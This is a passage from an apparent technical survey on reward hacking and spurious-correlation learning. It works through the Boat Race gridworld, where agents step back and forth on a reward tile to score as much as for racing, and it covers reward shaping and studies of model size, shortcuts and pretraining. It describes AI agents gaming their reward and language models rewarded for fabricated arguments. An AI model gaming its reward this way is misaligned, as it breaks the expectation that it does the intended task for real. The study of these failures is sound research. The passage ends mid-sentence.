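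The theorem applies to agents of any size, but it doesn't predict that any of them will hack their reward. If R and R* point in nearly the same direction, few policy changes raise one and lower the other, and training may never make them. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair as hackable even when the only evidence is some elaborate behaviour with low R and high R*. For example, they note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

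### Hacking relative to a baseline

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition closer to what designers worry about. It requires R and R* to be positively correlated over the states and actions visited by a reference policy, such as the one a system already uses. This excludes proxies that nobody would reasonably optimise. In the version restated by *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises R has a lower value under R* than the reference policy. The 2025 paper describes this as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

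If the cleaning robot's reference policy cleans each room with probability one half, its value under R* is 1.5. The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom has a correlation of 0.71 with R* over the robot's choices. A robot that maximises this proxy cleans both rooms, which raises R* to at least 2. This is not reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, even though the pair is hackable on the set of all stochastic policies. The attic-only proxy has a correlation of 0.45, and a robot that cleans only the attic gets R* = 1, below the reference policy.

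Skalse and colleagues' definition depends on whether any improvement in R could do harm, while Laidlaw and colleagues' depends on whether full optimisation leaves the designer worse off than under the reference policy. Under the second definition, an agent can exploit a loophole completely and still not count as hacking if the reference policy was poor.

### The Boat Race, step by step

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a set of small board-like environments for studying such failures. Each has a reward R that the agent receives and a hidden performance function R*. One of them, Boat Race, is a simple version of CoastRunners, small enough to calculate by hand. This is its board in DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds* code:

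```
#####
#A> #
#^#v#
# < #
#####
```

The # signs are walls. The agent starts at A, in the top left corner, and can move up, down, left or right. The track is a ring of eight cells, with an arrow tile in the middle of each side and a plain cell at each corner. The agent loses 1 point on every step and gains 3 when it enters an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow. An episode lasts 100 steps. R* is the number of clockwise steps minus the number of anticlockwise ones.

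On each full lap, the agent takes eight steps and enters four arrow tiles, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. In 100 steps it completes 12 laps, for 48 points, and has four steps left. It enters two more arrow tiles in those four steps and earns 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 points, for a total of 50.

To exploit the loophole, the agent moves right onto the first arrow tile, which earns 3 − 1 = 2 points, then left to the corner, which loses 1 point. Each pair of steps earns 1 point, so 50 pairs also earn 50.

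| Strategy over 100 steps | Arrow tiles entered clockwise | R | R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full laps | 50 | 150 − 100 = 50 | 100 |
| Back and forth on one tile | 50 | 150 − 100 = 50 | 0 |

The loophole therefore earns exactly as much as racing. No other policy can earn more, because arrow tiles are never next to each other and the agent can enter one at most every second step. Discounting later rewards doesn't break the tie, since both strategies earn +2 and −1 in alternation. Both also earn 10 in a 20-step version in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026).

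After each arrow tile, the agent can go on to the next corner or back to the last one, and from either corner it can enter an arrow tile on its next step. With 50 such choices, at least 2⁵⁰ routes (about 10¹⁵) earn the maximum reward, and only one of them goes forward every time.

In Boat Race, stepping back and forth earns as much per step as completing laps, whereas in CoastRunners circling scored more than racing. The tie in Boat Race depends on the layout. With two plain cells between arrow tiles, a lap would take 12 steps and earn 12 − 12 = 0, while stepping back and forth would still earn half a point per step and so score higher.

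Even with the tie, the pair of rewards is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. An agent that sails laps but wastes two steps against a wall enters 49 arrow tiles, so R = 47 and R* = 98. If it switches to stepping back and forth, R rises to 50 and R* falls to 0.

Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, whether the loophole counts as reward hacking depends on the reference agent. An agent that moves at random is as likely to go clockwise as anticlockwise, so it makes no net progress on average. Over its steps, R and R* have a correlation of about 0.53. With this agent as the reference, the loophole is not reward hacking, because the loophole's R* of 0 is no worse than the agent's. The loophole is reward hacking if the reference agent sails laps.

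Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow agents on Boat Race, each using a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Both earned high reward but moved back and forth instead of completing the race. The reward did not require them to move back and forth, so the explanation must lie in how they learned.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, trained ten small networks on R* itself, and all ten followed the track. They then gradually changed each network's weights so that its actions differed more and more from the original ones while its return under R stayed about the same. Three of the ten ended up moving back and forth on one tile. This confirms that nothing in R keeps a network on the track, even when the network starts there. It does not estimate how often training finds the loophole,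 because the search deliberately looked for different behaviour.

### Only sampled behaviour earns reward

An agent can't learn from reward that a behaviour is good until it has tried that behaviour. Shared weights may make an untried behaviour more likely by accident, but the agent can't reinforce it directly. This applies to both loopholes and intended solutions, so whichever the agent finds first has an advantage.

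Leike and colleagues' agents explored by moving at random, which the researchers describe as inefficient. In Boat Race, an agent that picks each of the four moves with equal probability starts an episode with "right, left" one time in 16 and with a perfect lap one time in 65,536 (4⁸). These odds overstate the difficulty of learning to race, because the agent earns points at every arrow tile and doesn't need to complete a lap by luck.

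Yet even with these partial rewards, the loophole is easier to learn than a full lap. Suppose an agent on the first arrow tile has learned to move right from its starting corner but still moves at random everywhere else. If it goes back to that corner, its next step earns 2 points. If it goes forward to the next corner, it has one chance in four of entering the next arrow tile, so its next step earns 3/4 − 1 = −0.25 points on average. Going back is therefore better until the agent has mastered the whole track, when the two moves become equally good. Stepping back and forth requires the right move in two cells, whereas a lap requires it in eight. Leike and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is a plausible reason why both of their agents ended up with the loophole.

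A single training update shows how this advantage turns into a habit. In a group-relative update, the agent samples several trajectories from the same starting point and compares each one's reward with the group's. A trajectory's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes the actions in a trajectory more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. (Huang and colleagues standardise their estimates in the same way, but over a larger collection of steps.)

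Take Boat Race with episodes of eight steps and an agent that samples these four trajectories:

| Trajectory | R | Advantage | R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves back and forth on the first arrow tile | 12 − 8 = 4 | +1.26 | 0 |
| Sails clockwise but hits the wall twice | 9 − 8 = 1 | +0.63 | 6 |
| Takes two steps forward, then hits the wall six times | 3 − 8 = −5 | −0.63 | 2 |
| Hits the wall eight times | 0 − 8 = −8 | −1.26 | 0 |

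The average reward is −2 and the standard deviation is 4.74. The loophole gets twice as large an advantage as the clumsy lap, even though the clumsy lap made the most progress.

Consider only the agent's first decision on the first arrow tile, and suppose it was equally likely to go forward or back. The first trajectory went back and had an advantage of +1.26. The second went forward with +0.63, which counts against going back, and the third went forward with −0.63, which counts in favour of it. The fourth never reached the tile. The total in favour of going back is 1.26 − 0.63 + 0.63 = 1.26, or 0.32 when averaged over the four trajectories. With a step size of 1, this raises the log-odds of going back from 0 to 0.32 and its probability from 50% to 58%, so the agent will sample the loophole more often in the next group.

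If the agent had not sampled the loophole, the same update would have made it more likely to go forward. Replacing the first trajectory with a second copy of the third gives rewards of 1, −5, −5 and −8. The clumsy lap is then the only trajectory with a positive advantage, +1.61, and the update raises the probability of going forward to 57%.

Later updates can't correct the habit. Suppose the agent eventually masters both strategies and samples a group of four runs: two perfect laps and two runs of stepping back and forth. All four earn 4 points, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

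Wang and colleagues describe a similar situation in language model training. Evaluators give the same score to different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, and optimisation moves towards whichever way of earning a high score is easier. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models on Boat Race itself.

Longer training could uncover loopholes that a shorter run would miss, because the agent explores more. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting an exploit, an agent has about a 10% chance of finding it in 1,000 attempts and will almost certainly find it in 100,000. But longer training could also uncover an equally rare intended solution, so exploration alone doesn't determine whether larger agents will game their rewards more.

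### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add intermediate rewards because the final goal is too hard to reach by chance. The arrow tiles in Boat Race serve this purpose, but they also create the loophole. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of intermediate reward that avoids this problem. Leike and colleagues point out that the Boat Race reward does not have this form.

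The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that estimates how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the amount by which each step of delay reduces the value of a reward. With γ = 1, the agent gains the increase in potential when it moves to a better state and pays back the same amount when it returns. If it goes from state A to B to C and back to A, the extra rewards are

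[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

Each potential is added once and subtracted once around any loop, so the sum is zero. The bonuses in Boat Race don't cancel this way, because stepping onto an arrow tile earns 3 points and stepping back loses only the usual 1 point per step.

With γ below 1, the extra rewards around a single loop may not sum to exactly zero, but the agent still can't control the total. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the discounted extra rewards over T steps add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. In an endless task with a bounded potential, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). This is the same for every policy from a given starting state, so the policies keep the same order as under the original reward. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment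 or the original reward, this is the only form of added reward that is sure to preserve the best policies, apart from simple rescaling of the reward.

A better-designed Boat Race could give the agent 10 points for each completed clockwise lap and use a potential to guide it clockwise. The cells could be numbered clockwise from 0 at the start to 7 just before it, with each cell's number as its potential. With γ = 1, the agent then gains 1 extra point for each clockwise step until it crosses back into the starting cell, where it loses 7. These extra points cancel over a full lap, leaving only the 10 points for completing it, and they also cancel when the agent moves back and forth.

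Even in this design, an agent that moves backwards from cell 0 to cell 7 immediately gains 7 extra points. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that steps within a loop can have positive extra rewards even though no policy gains by looping. The agent loses the 7 points when it moves forward again, but it would keep them if the episode ended first. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore requires the potential to be zero in every final state, so that the agent loses the potential of its last position when the episode ends.

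Some extensions of reward shaping lose the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method that converts any reward into a potential that depends on actions as well as states. Later work showed that this method can change which policy is best.

In the terms of Skalse and colleagues' theorem, a correct reward with potential-based shaping is one of the few unhackable proxies, because it ranks all policies in the same order as R*. If the original reward is incorrect, shaping preserves its incorrect ranking. If the designer keeps the arrow bonuses in Boat Race and adds shaping, racing and stepping back and forth still tie. In CoastRunners, shaping would not have made racing score more than circling. Shaping also preserves exploits that rely on bugs. Feldt's simulator recorded some carrier landings as free of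 stress, and these would have kept their near-perfect scores because shaping changes neither the simulator nor the order of the policies.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that the choice of shaping potential changes how quickly an agent learns, even though it leaves the best policies unchanged. When two strategies tie, as in Boat Race, a well-chosen potential might help the agent learn the intended one first, but it would give the agent no incentive to keep using that strategy.

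## Larger networks trained on the same data

Adding parameters to a classifier can make it worse on the minority group even while its average accuracy improves. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues found this on two image datasets, but only when training gave extra weight to minority examples. With ordinary training, networks of every size tested did badly on the minority group.

### Waterbirds and CelebA at different sizes

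The datasets were Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the network had to learn whether the person in each one has blond hair. Gender is the spurious feature, because few of the blond people are men. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show a blond man.

For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained ten-layer image networks with widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed every image through a fixed, pretrained network, randomly combined its outputs into between 1 and 10,000 new features, and trained a linear classifier on those features. Adding features made the classifier larger, but the pretrained network's outputs for each image stayed the same.

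Their main experiments used reweighting, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data. All four groups then count equally, so each of the 56 waterbirds on land has about 62 times the weight of one of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The table shows the error on new images from the worst group:

| Dataset | Small model, reweighted | Large model, reweighted | Any size, ordinary training |
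|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |

The small models misclassified 12.4% of the training images in their worst group on CelebA, where they had a width of 1, and 17.7% on Waterbirds, where they had 90 random features. The large models fitted every training image.

Average error fell as the models grew. With ordinary training, the lowest average errors were 4.6% on CelebA (at width 96) and 4.2% on Waterbirds (with 6,000 features). A designer who checked only the average would choose a large model.

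The large reweighted models classified every training image in the smallest groups correctly, but made the most mistakes on new images from those groups. They must have fitted those training images using patterns that don't carry over to new ones, which Sagawa and colleagues informally call memorising. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the same problem under ordinary training. Its models often classified all the minority training images correctly, but in several cases their worst-group accuracy on new images was below 10%.

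### Why a large network memorises the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that when many solutions fit all the training data, training favours those that memorise the fewest examples. In the earlier example of 950 bird photographs with the usual background and 50 with swapped ones, a network that uses the background rule has to memorise only the 50 swapped photographs. A network that uses the bird rule has to memorise 100, because that rule gets one photograph in ten wrong in either group.

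A network too small to memorise anything makes all the mistakes of whichever rule it uses. With ordinary training, the background rule has the lower error (5%, versus 10% for the bird rule). Reweighting makes the two groups count equally, which raises the background rule's error to 50% and leaves the bird rule's at 10%.

A large network can use either rule and memorise its mistakes, so both rules lead to zero training error. The background rule leaves 50 photographs to memorise and the bird rule leaves 100, and reweighting doesn't change these numbers. Discarding 900 of the majority photographs does change them:

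| Training data | Small network: error of background rule / bird rule | Large network: photographs to memorise with background rule / bird rule |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, equal weights | 5% / 10% | 50 / 100 |
| All 1,000, reweighted | 50% / 10% | 50 / 100 |
| 50 from each group | 50% / 10% | 50 / 10 |

Sagawa and colleagues worked out this idea for a linear classifier. Each example contains one number for the core feature, one for the spurious feature, and N noise numbers unrelated to the label. If N is large, the noise in one example hardly overlaps with the noise in any other. The classifier can then correct its answer on a single training example by adding a multiple of that example's noise to its weights, which barely affects its other answers.

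Once the classifier can fit every example, it approaches the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Each memorised example adds a similar amount to the sum of the squared weights, ‖w‖². For n examples, of which n_min are in the minority, the paper proves two bounds:

- Some classifier that ignores the core feature fits all the data with ‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂n_min/σ².
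- Every classifier that ignores the spurious feature and fits all the data has ‖w‖² ≥ γ₃n/σ².

Here σ² measures the strength of the noise numbers, and γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ are constants. The first bound grows only with the size of the minority, because the spurious feature gives the right answer for the majority. The second grows with the size of the whole dataset, because the core feature is noisy in every group and the classifier has to memorise a fixed share of all the examples. If the minority is small enough, the classifier with the smallest weights relies on the spurious feature.

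The main theorem covers data in which at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples are in the majority and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature. If the data also has enough noise features, the worst-group error is almost certain to be at least two thirds. A reweighted classifier can keep that error below one quarter when there are no noise features, because it then has no way to memorise examples.

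That imbalance is far greater than in Waterbirds or CelebA, but the same effect appeared in simulations with a 90% majority, where the worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and levelled off at around 55% for large ones. Larger models did better than small ones when the groups were equal in size or when the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one. Sagawa and colleagues point out that real networks may rely on a spurious feature for other reasons, for instance because the core feature requires a more complex function.

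### Discarding majority examples

The maximum-margin solution also explains why reweighting doesn't help large models. This solution depends on the smallest margin in the training set, and giving an example more weight in the loss doesn't change that example's margin. In the linear model, reweighted and ordinary training therefore produce the same classifier.

Subsampling randomly removes examples until every group is the same size as the smallest one. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images. With subsampling, larger models had lower average and worst-group error. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the photographs had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 11.3% and 25.6% for the width-1 network trained with reweighting on all the photographs.

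Another option is to keep all the images but make memorising harder. Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on the sum of the squared weights, so that large reweighted models no longer fitted every training image. The penalty reduced these models' worst-group error but increased their average error. On CelebA a small network still had the lowest worst-group error, but on Waterbirds larger models seemed to do better with the penalty.

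### Larger networks with ordinary training

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, reached a more favourable conclusion about size. They trained without reweighting, because designers often don't know which examples belong to a minority group. They tested several families of image network and the language model BERT on Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI, where negation was the spurious feature.

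When the networks started from random weights, size made almost no difference to worst-group error. Larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and about the same on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Sagawa and colleagues found that increasing model size raised worst-group error with reweighting, which Pham and colleagues did not use. Without reweighting, neither team found that size raised it. Pham and colleagues also repeated the random-features experiment on Waterbirds with ordinary training. Worst-group error fell at first and then stayed around 50%, close to the 44% that Sagawa and colleagues found.

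Pretraining accounts for the improvement. Sagawa and colleagues used the same pretrained network for Waterbirds at every model size, so their larger models received the same image features as their smaller ones. Pham and colleagues used larger pretrained networks, which may have learned better features before training on Waterbirds. The improvement they found is therefore not purely due to having more parameters for the same data.

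Pham and colleagues trained each network until it fitted all or nearly all of the training data, so early stopping does not explain the difference. They averaged the error over the last ten training passes.

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) also reports that extra parameters can harm worst-group accuracy, but finds that larger models generally do better with both suitable pretraining and class balancing. Class balancing requires only the class labels, such as waterbird and landbird, and not the background of each image.

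Increasing model size also helped much less than methods that use group labels. Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds with ordinary training, compared with 84.6% in earlier work that directly minimised the loss of the worst group.

The learning rate may complicate these comparisons. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that large learning rates made networks rely less on spurious features across a range of architectures and datasets. Pham and colleagues used one learning rate for all the networks in each series, so tuning it separately for each size might have changed the trend.

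### Regularisation and size in linear regression

Ordinary training is easier to analyse in linear regression. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study inputs with a core part and a spurious part, where the label depends only on the core part. To measure a model's reliance on the spurious part, they combine one example's spurious part with the core part of an unrelated example, then compute the covariance between the model's output and the first example's label. If the model ignores the spurious part, this covariance is zero.

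With enough examples and no penalty on the weights, the covariance is zero on average, even if the two parts are strongly correlated. Ordinary least squares then recovers the true weights apart from random error. Ridge regularisation, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, changes this. Bombari and Mondelli show that for large datasets the covariance is close to that of a model with the weights

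(Σ + τI)⁻¹Σθ*,

where θ* is the true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, I is the identity matrix, and τ is an effective penalty that depends on λ and the data.

Suppose the input has one core number and one spurious number, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If the label equals the core number, the formula gives:

| Effective penalty τ | Weight on core number | Weight on spurious number |
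|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.313 |

Two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight, so the penalty is smaller when the weight is spread over both numbers. With a correlation of 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the spurious number would get a weight of only 0.05. Bombari and Mondelli also link reliance on the spurious part to its simplicity, which they measure by how much it varies along a single direction.

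They prove that the λ with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where increasing λ increases reliance on the spurious part. A designer who tunes λ on data like the training data will therefore get a model that relies somewhat on the spurious part.

Bombari and Mondelli prove an equivalence between regularised linear regression and models built on random features, like those Sagawa and colleagues used for Waterbirds. The strength of the effective penalty depends on how many more parameters the model has than it needs, so the number of parameters can change the model's reliance on the spurious part in the same way λ does.

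Bombari and Mondelli found that a penalty pulled their regression model away from the core feature, which seems to conflict with the finding by Sagawa and colleagues that a penalty helps the worst group. The large models in Sagawa and colleagues' study would have memorised the minority examples without a penalty, but Bombari and Mondelli's model had enough data to find the core feature without one.

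### Parity features

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares transformers, the architecture behind current language models, with fully connected networks. The features are parities. The network receives a string of d bits, and the label depends on whether an odd number of 1s appear in a subset of about half the bits. The network has to discover which bits are in the subset. A longer string makes the feature less available, and flipping some labels makes it less predictive.

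The plain networks overfitted noisy labels but learned longer parities with more data. With 10,000 training updates, they reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformers were more robust to noise but worse at learning long parities.

Under the same fixed budget, more data eventually made the transformers worse. The table shows their accuracy on an 18-bit parity task, where guessing scores 50%. For the last column, Paren increased the number of updates in proportion to the number of examples.

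| Training examples | Fixed budget: training / test accuracy | Scaled budget: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

With a fixed budget of 10,000 updates, the transformer memorised a set of 2,400 examples without finding the rule. With 80,000 examples, it didn't fit even the training data. Each update uses 256 examples, so the budget covers a set of 8,000 about 320 times but a set of 80,000 only about 32 times. Paren attributes the drop in accuracy to slow optimisation, not to a limit on what the transformer could eventually learn.

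Fewer repetitions are only part of the explanation. On a 22-bit parity with the scaled budget, the transformer saw each example about 320 times regardless of dataset size. Its training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples and 77.1% with 240,000, even though the run on the larger dataset had ten times as many updates. Its test accuracy was still higher with the larger dataset (70.2% versus 59.7%).

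The effect of width is harder to isolate. In one comparison, accuracy fell when Paren doubled the transformer's width and training budget and used 30 times as many examples. But the data grew much more than the budget, so the drop doesn't show that the extra width lowered accuracy.

Another experiment used five features, each more predictive than the last but harder to learn, so the easier ones acted as shortcuts. No model came close to 100% accuracy on new examples. With 8,000 training examples, a narrow transformer reached nearly 78%, far above the best plain network, but the plain networks did better on larger datasets. The best training set size for a transformer depended on its width, and only two widths did best with the largest set.

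Memorisation also appeared in a test with five easy features, each right 60% of the time, and one harder feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both plain networks and transformers could fit nearly all the data, but they usually failed to learn the harder feature if it had ten or more bits. Unlimited new examples made the plain networks more accurate but often made the transformers less accurate.

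These comparisons don't isolate the effect of architecture. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the plain network, and the two also used different learning rates and regularisation.

### Depth in logical deduction

Additional layers may help more when a task requires several steps in sequence. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers to decide whether a query follows from a set of facts and rules. For example, if A and B are facts and the rules are "A and B imply C" and "C implies D", then D follows in two steps.

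Randomly generated problems contain shortcuts. In the original data, the right answer correlated with the number of rules (0.28) and with the number of times the query appeared (0.43). Vompa and Tammet weakened these shortcuts by adding nearly identical copies of problems, but with the opposite answer. To make a query unprovable, for instance, they removed facts or rules that its proof needed and added others to keep the problem similarly complex. In the combined data, the correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.08.

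Vompa and Tammet tested eight-layer models on problems from a different generator. For models that had also learned to write out proofs, the new data raised the accuracy of direct answers by about 7 percentage points on problems as deep as those in training and by about 9 points on deeper ones. It made no clear difference at the training depth for models that had not learned to write out proofs. The researchers suggest that a model that depends entirely on shortcuts may have nothing else to learn from when the shortcuts disappear.

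Increasing the number of layers from 8 to 128 while keeping the dataset the same size made direct answers about as accurate as answers with written-out reasoning on proofs of up to six steps, the longest in training. Written-out reasoning remained better on longer proofs. Feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, gave no systematic benefit in the standard eight-layer models.

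In Vompa and Tammet's experiment, extra depth helped the model carry out more steps of the intended procedure. The experiment doesn't show that depth removes shortcuts, because they had already weakened the shortcuts in the data. In the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, where the shortcut remained fully available, deeper networks relied on it more.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that fails on the minority group may not have learned the core feature, or it may have learned the feature but given it too little weight. To distinguish these cases, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested Waterbirds networks on the same birds against a plain grey background. A network with ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A second network,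 trained only on birds with matching backgrounds, scored 38.4% and 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds, but misleading backgrounds caused many of their errors.

Deep Feature Reweighting trains a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal-sized groups. It raised worst-group accuracy on all four benchmarks tested but lowered average accuracy somewhat. In the fourth benchmark, CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not.

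| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, before → after | Average accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

These networks were pretrained, so they may already have recognised birds before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also used collages like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit above a second picture, and got similar results without pretraining. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, a network given a new last layer could classify the second picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone.

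When the digit always matched the label, the method still worked if the second picture showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but it did not work well with a car or a truck. In that case, the earlier layers had not learned enough about the core feature for a new last layer to use.

Last-layer retraining needs balanced held-out data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) finds that the method does no better than ordinary training when the held-out set has the same imbalance as the training set. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested it on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

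So the networks trained on Waterbirds and CelebA already had enough parameters to learn the core feature, and a new last layer adds no parameters. The Waterbirds experiment by Sagawa and colleagues supports this, because all their classifiers used the same fixed description of each image. Adding parameters on top of it increased the worst-group error with reweighting and reduced it with subsampling. A larger network might still help in cases like the cars and trucks, where the smaller network had not learned the core feature. But size alone may not be enough, since GoogLeNet ignored the vehicles in the collages of Shah and colleagues even though it was large enough to learn them.

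## Larger models pretrained on more data

In Pham and colleagues' experiments, larger networks did better on Waterbirds only with pretraining, which means learning from a large body of other text or images before starting on a narrow task. Larger pretrained models are usually more accurate on examples where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, but they may still rely on the shortcut as much as smaller models do, or more.

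### Accuracy and reliance

Suppose a spurious feature points to the wrong answer in every test example. A model uses that feature in a fraction s of the examples and the core feature in the rest, where it answers correctly with probability q. Its accuracy is then (1 − s) × q.

| Model | Follows the shortcut (s) | Skill with the core feature (q) | Accuracy where the shortcut misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
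| Small | 20% | 60% | 48% |
| Large | 30% | 95% | 66.5% |

The large model is 18.5 points more accurate, although it follows the shortcut more often. It gains more accuracy from better use of the core feature than it loses by relying more on the spurious one.

To measure reliance on a spurious feature, researchers have to change only that feature and see how the model's answers change. In this example, removing the misleading feature would raise the small model's accuracy by 12 points and the large model's by 28.5. When accuracy on misleading examples is close to perfect, it is enough to show that reliance is low, because a model that is right on 97% of them can be following the shortcut on at most 3%.

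### Pretrained language models on HANS

Early evidence that scale helps came from language models on HANS, the test in which shared words wrongly suggest entailment. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) compared two sizes of BERT (110 million and 340 million parameters) and two sizes of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but learned from ten times as much text. They fine-tuned (continued training) each model on MultiNLI, and also trained one BERT on that task from random weights.

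| Model | Pretraining text | Accuracy on MultiNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | none | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

More parameters and more pretraining text both helped, but Tu and colleagues found that the models still needed the MultiNLI training data to include exceptions to the shortcut. These exceptions are non-entailments in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and they make up 727 of the 393,000 examples, or less than 0.2%.

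To test how much these exceptions mattered, the researchers removed non-entailment examples from the training data, starting with those whose two sentences shared the most words. With 6.4% of the data removed, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, like the model without pretraining. Removing the same number of examples at random did not cause this drop. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others. Pretraining therefore helped the models learn from a few exceptions, but it did not enable them to infer a pattern that was absent from the task's data.

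The number of exceptions a model needs also depends on how hard they are. In a second task, models decided whether two questions mean the same thing. The training data contained only 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings. On PAWS, a test made of such pairs, the best pretrained model scored 42.6% and the one without pretraining 40.6%. Tu and colleagues then trained models on examples like those in each test. All quickly reached 100% on HANS, but they struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS even with nearly 12,000 examples. Sentences in PAWS are on average more than twice as long as those in HANS, and their grammar is more complex.

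Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, extended the comparison to much smaller models. As BERT grew from 4.4 million to 41.7 million parameters, its accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 67% to 80%, but its accuracy on HANS stayed between 50% and 52%. HANS accuracy then rose to 69% at 110 million parameters and 78% at 340 million. ALBERT, which reuses the same parameters in several layers, also scored 69% with only 11 million, so performance on HANS did not depend on parameter count alone.

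Details of the fine-tuning mattered about as much as size. BERT-base averaged 54% on HANS with one training program and 69% with another, though its MultiNLI accuracy was almost the same. Tu and colleagues found that accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. A researcher who stopped training after three passes would have underestimated what the model could learn.

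Bhargava and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring reliance on shortcuts. They took training examples on which BERT-base and RoBERTa-base had low confidence, and inserted random characters into 30% of the content words. Accuracy on entailments rose by 18 points for BERT and 12 for RoBERTa, while accuracy on contradictions fell by 29 and 8 points respectively. The researchers suggest that the inserted characters hid the subtler evidence but left enough shared words to push the models towards entailment.

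RoBERTa-base scored 78% on HANS in their experiments, but this fairly good score did not mean that the bias had gone. When they deleted, swapped or substituted characters, RoBERTa's accuracy on entailments or contradictions changed less than BERT's in seven of the eight comparisons. More pretraining may have weakened the bias, although the two models had different sets of difficult examples.

### How pretraining helps the core feature

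Pretraining makes core features more available, in Hermann and colleagues' terms. A network that has already learned much of grammar from ordinary text only has to learn that grammar matters for this task, rather than learn grammar itself from 727 exceptions.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's estimate of how long the core feature takes to overtake the shortcut in the XOR problem gives a sense of the effect. It doesn't include pretraining, but a larger starting weight on the core feature is a rough stand-in for it:

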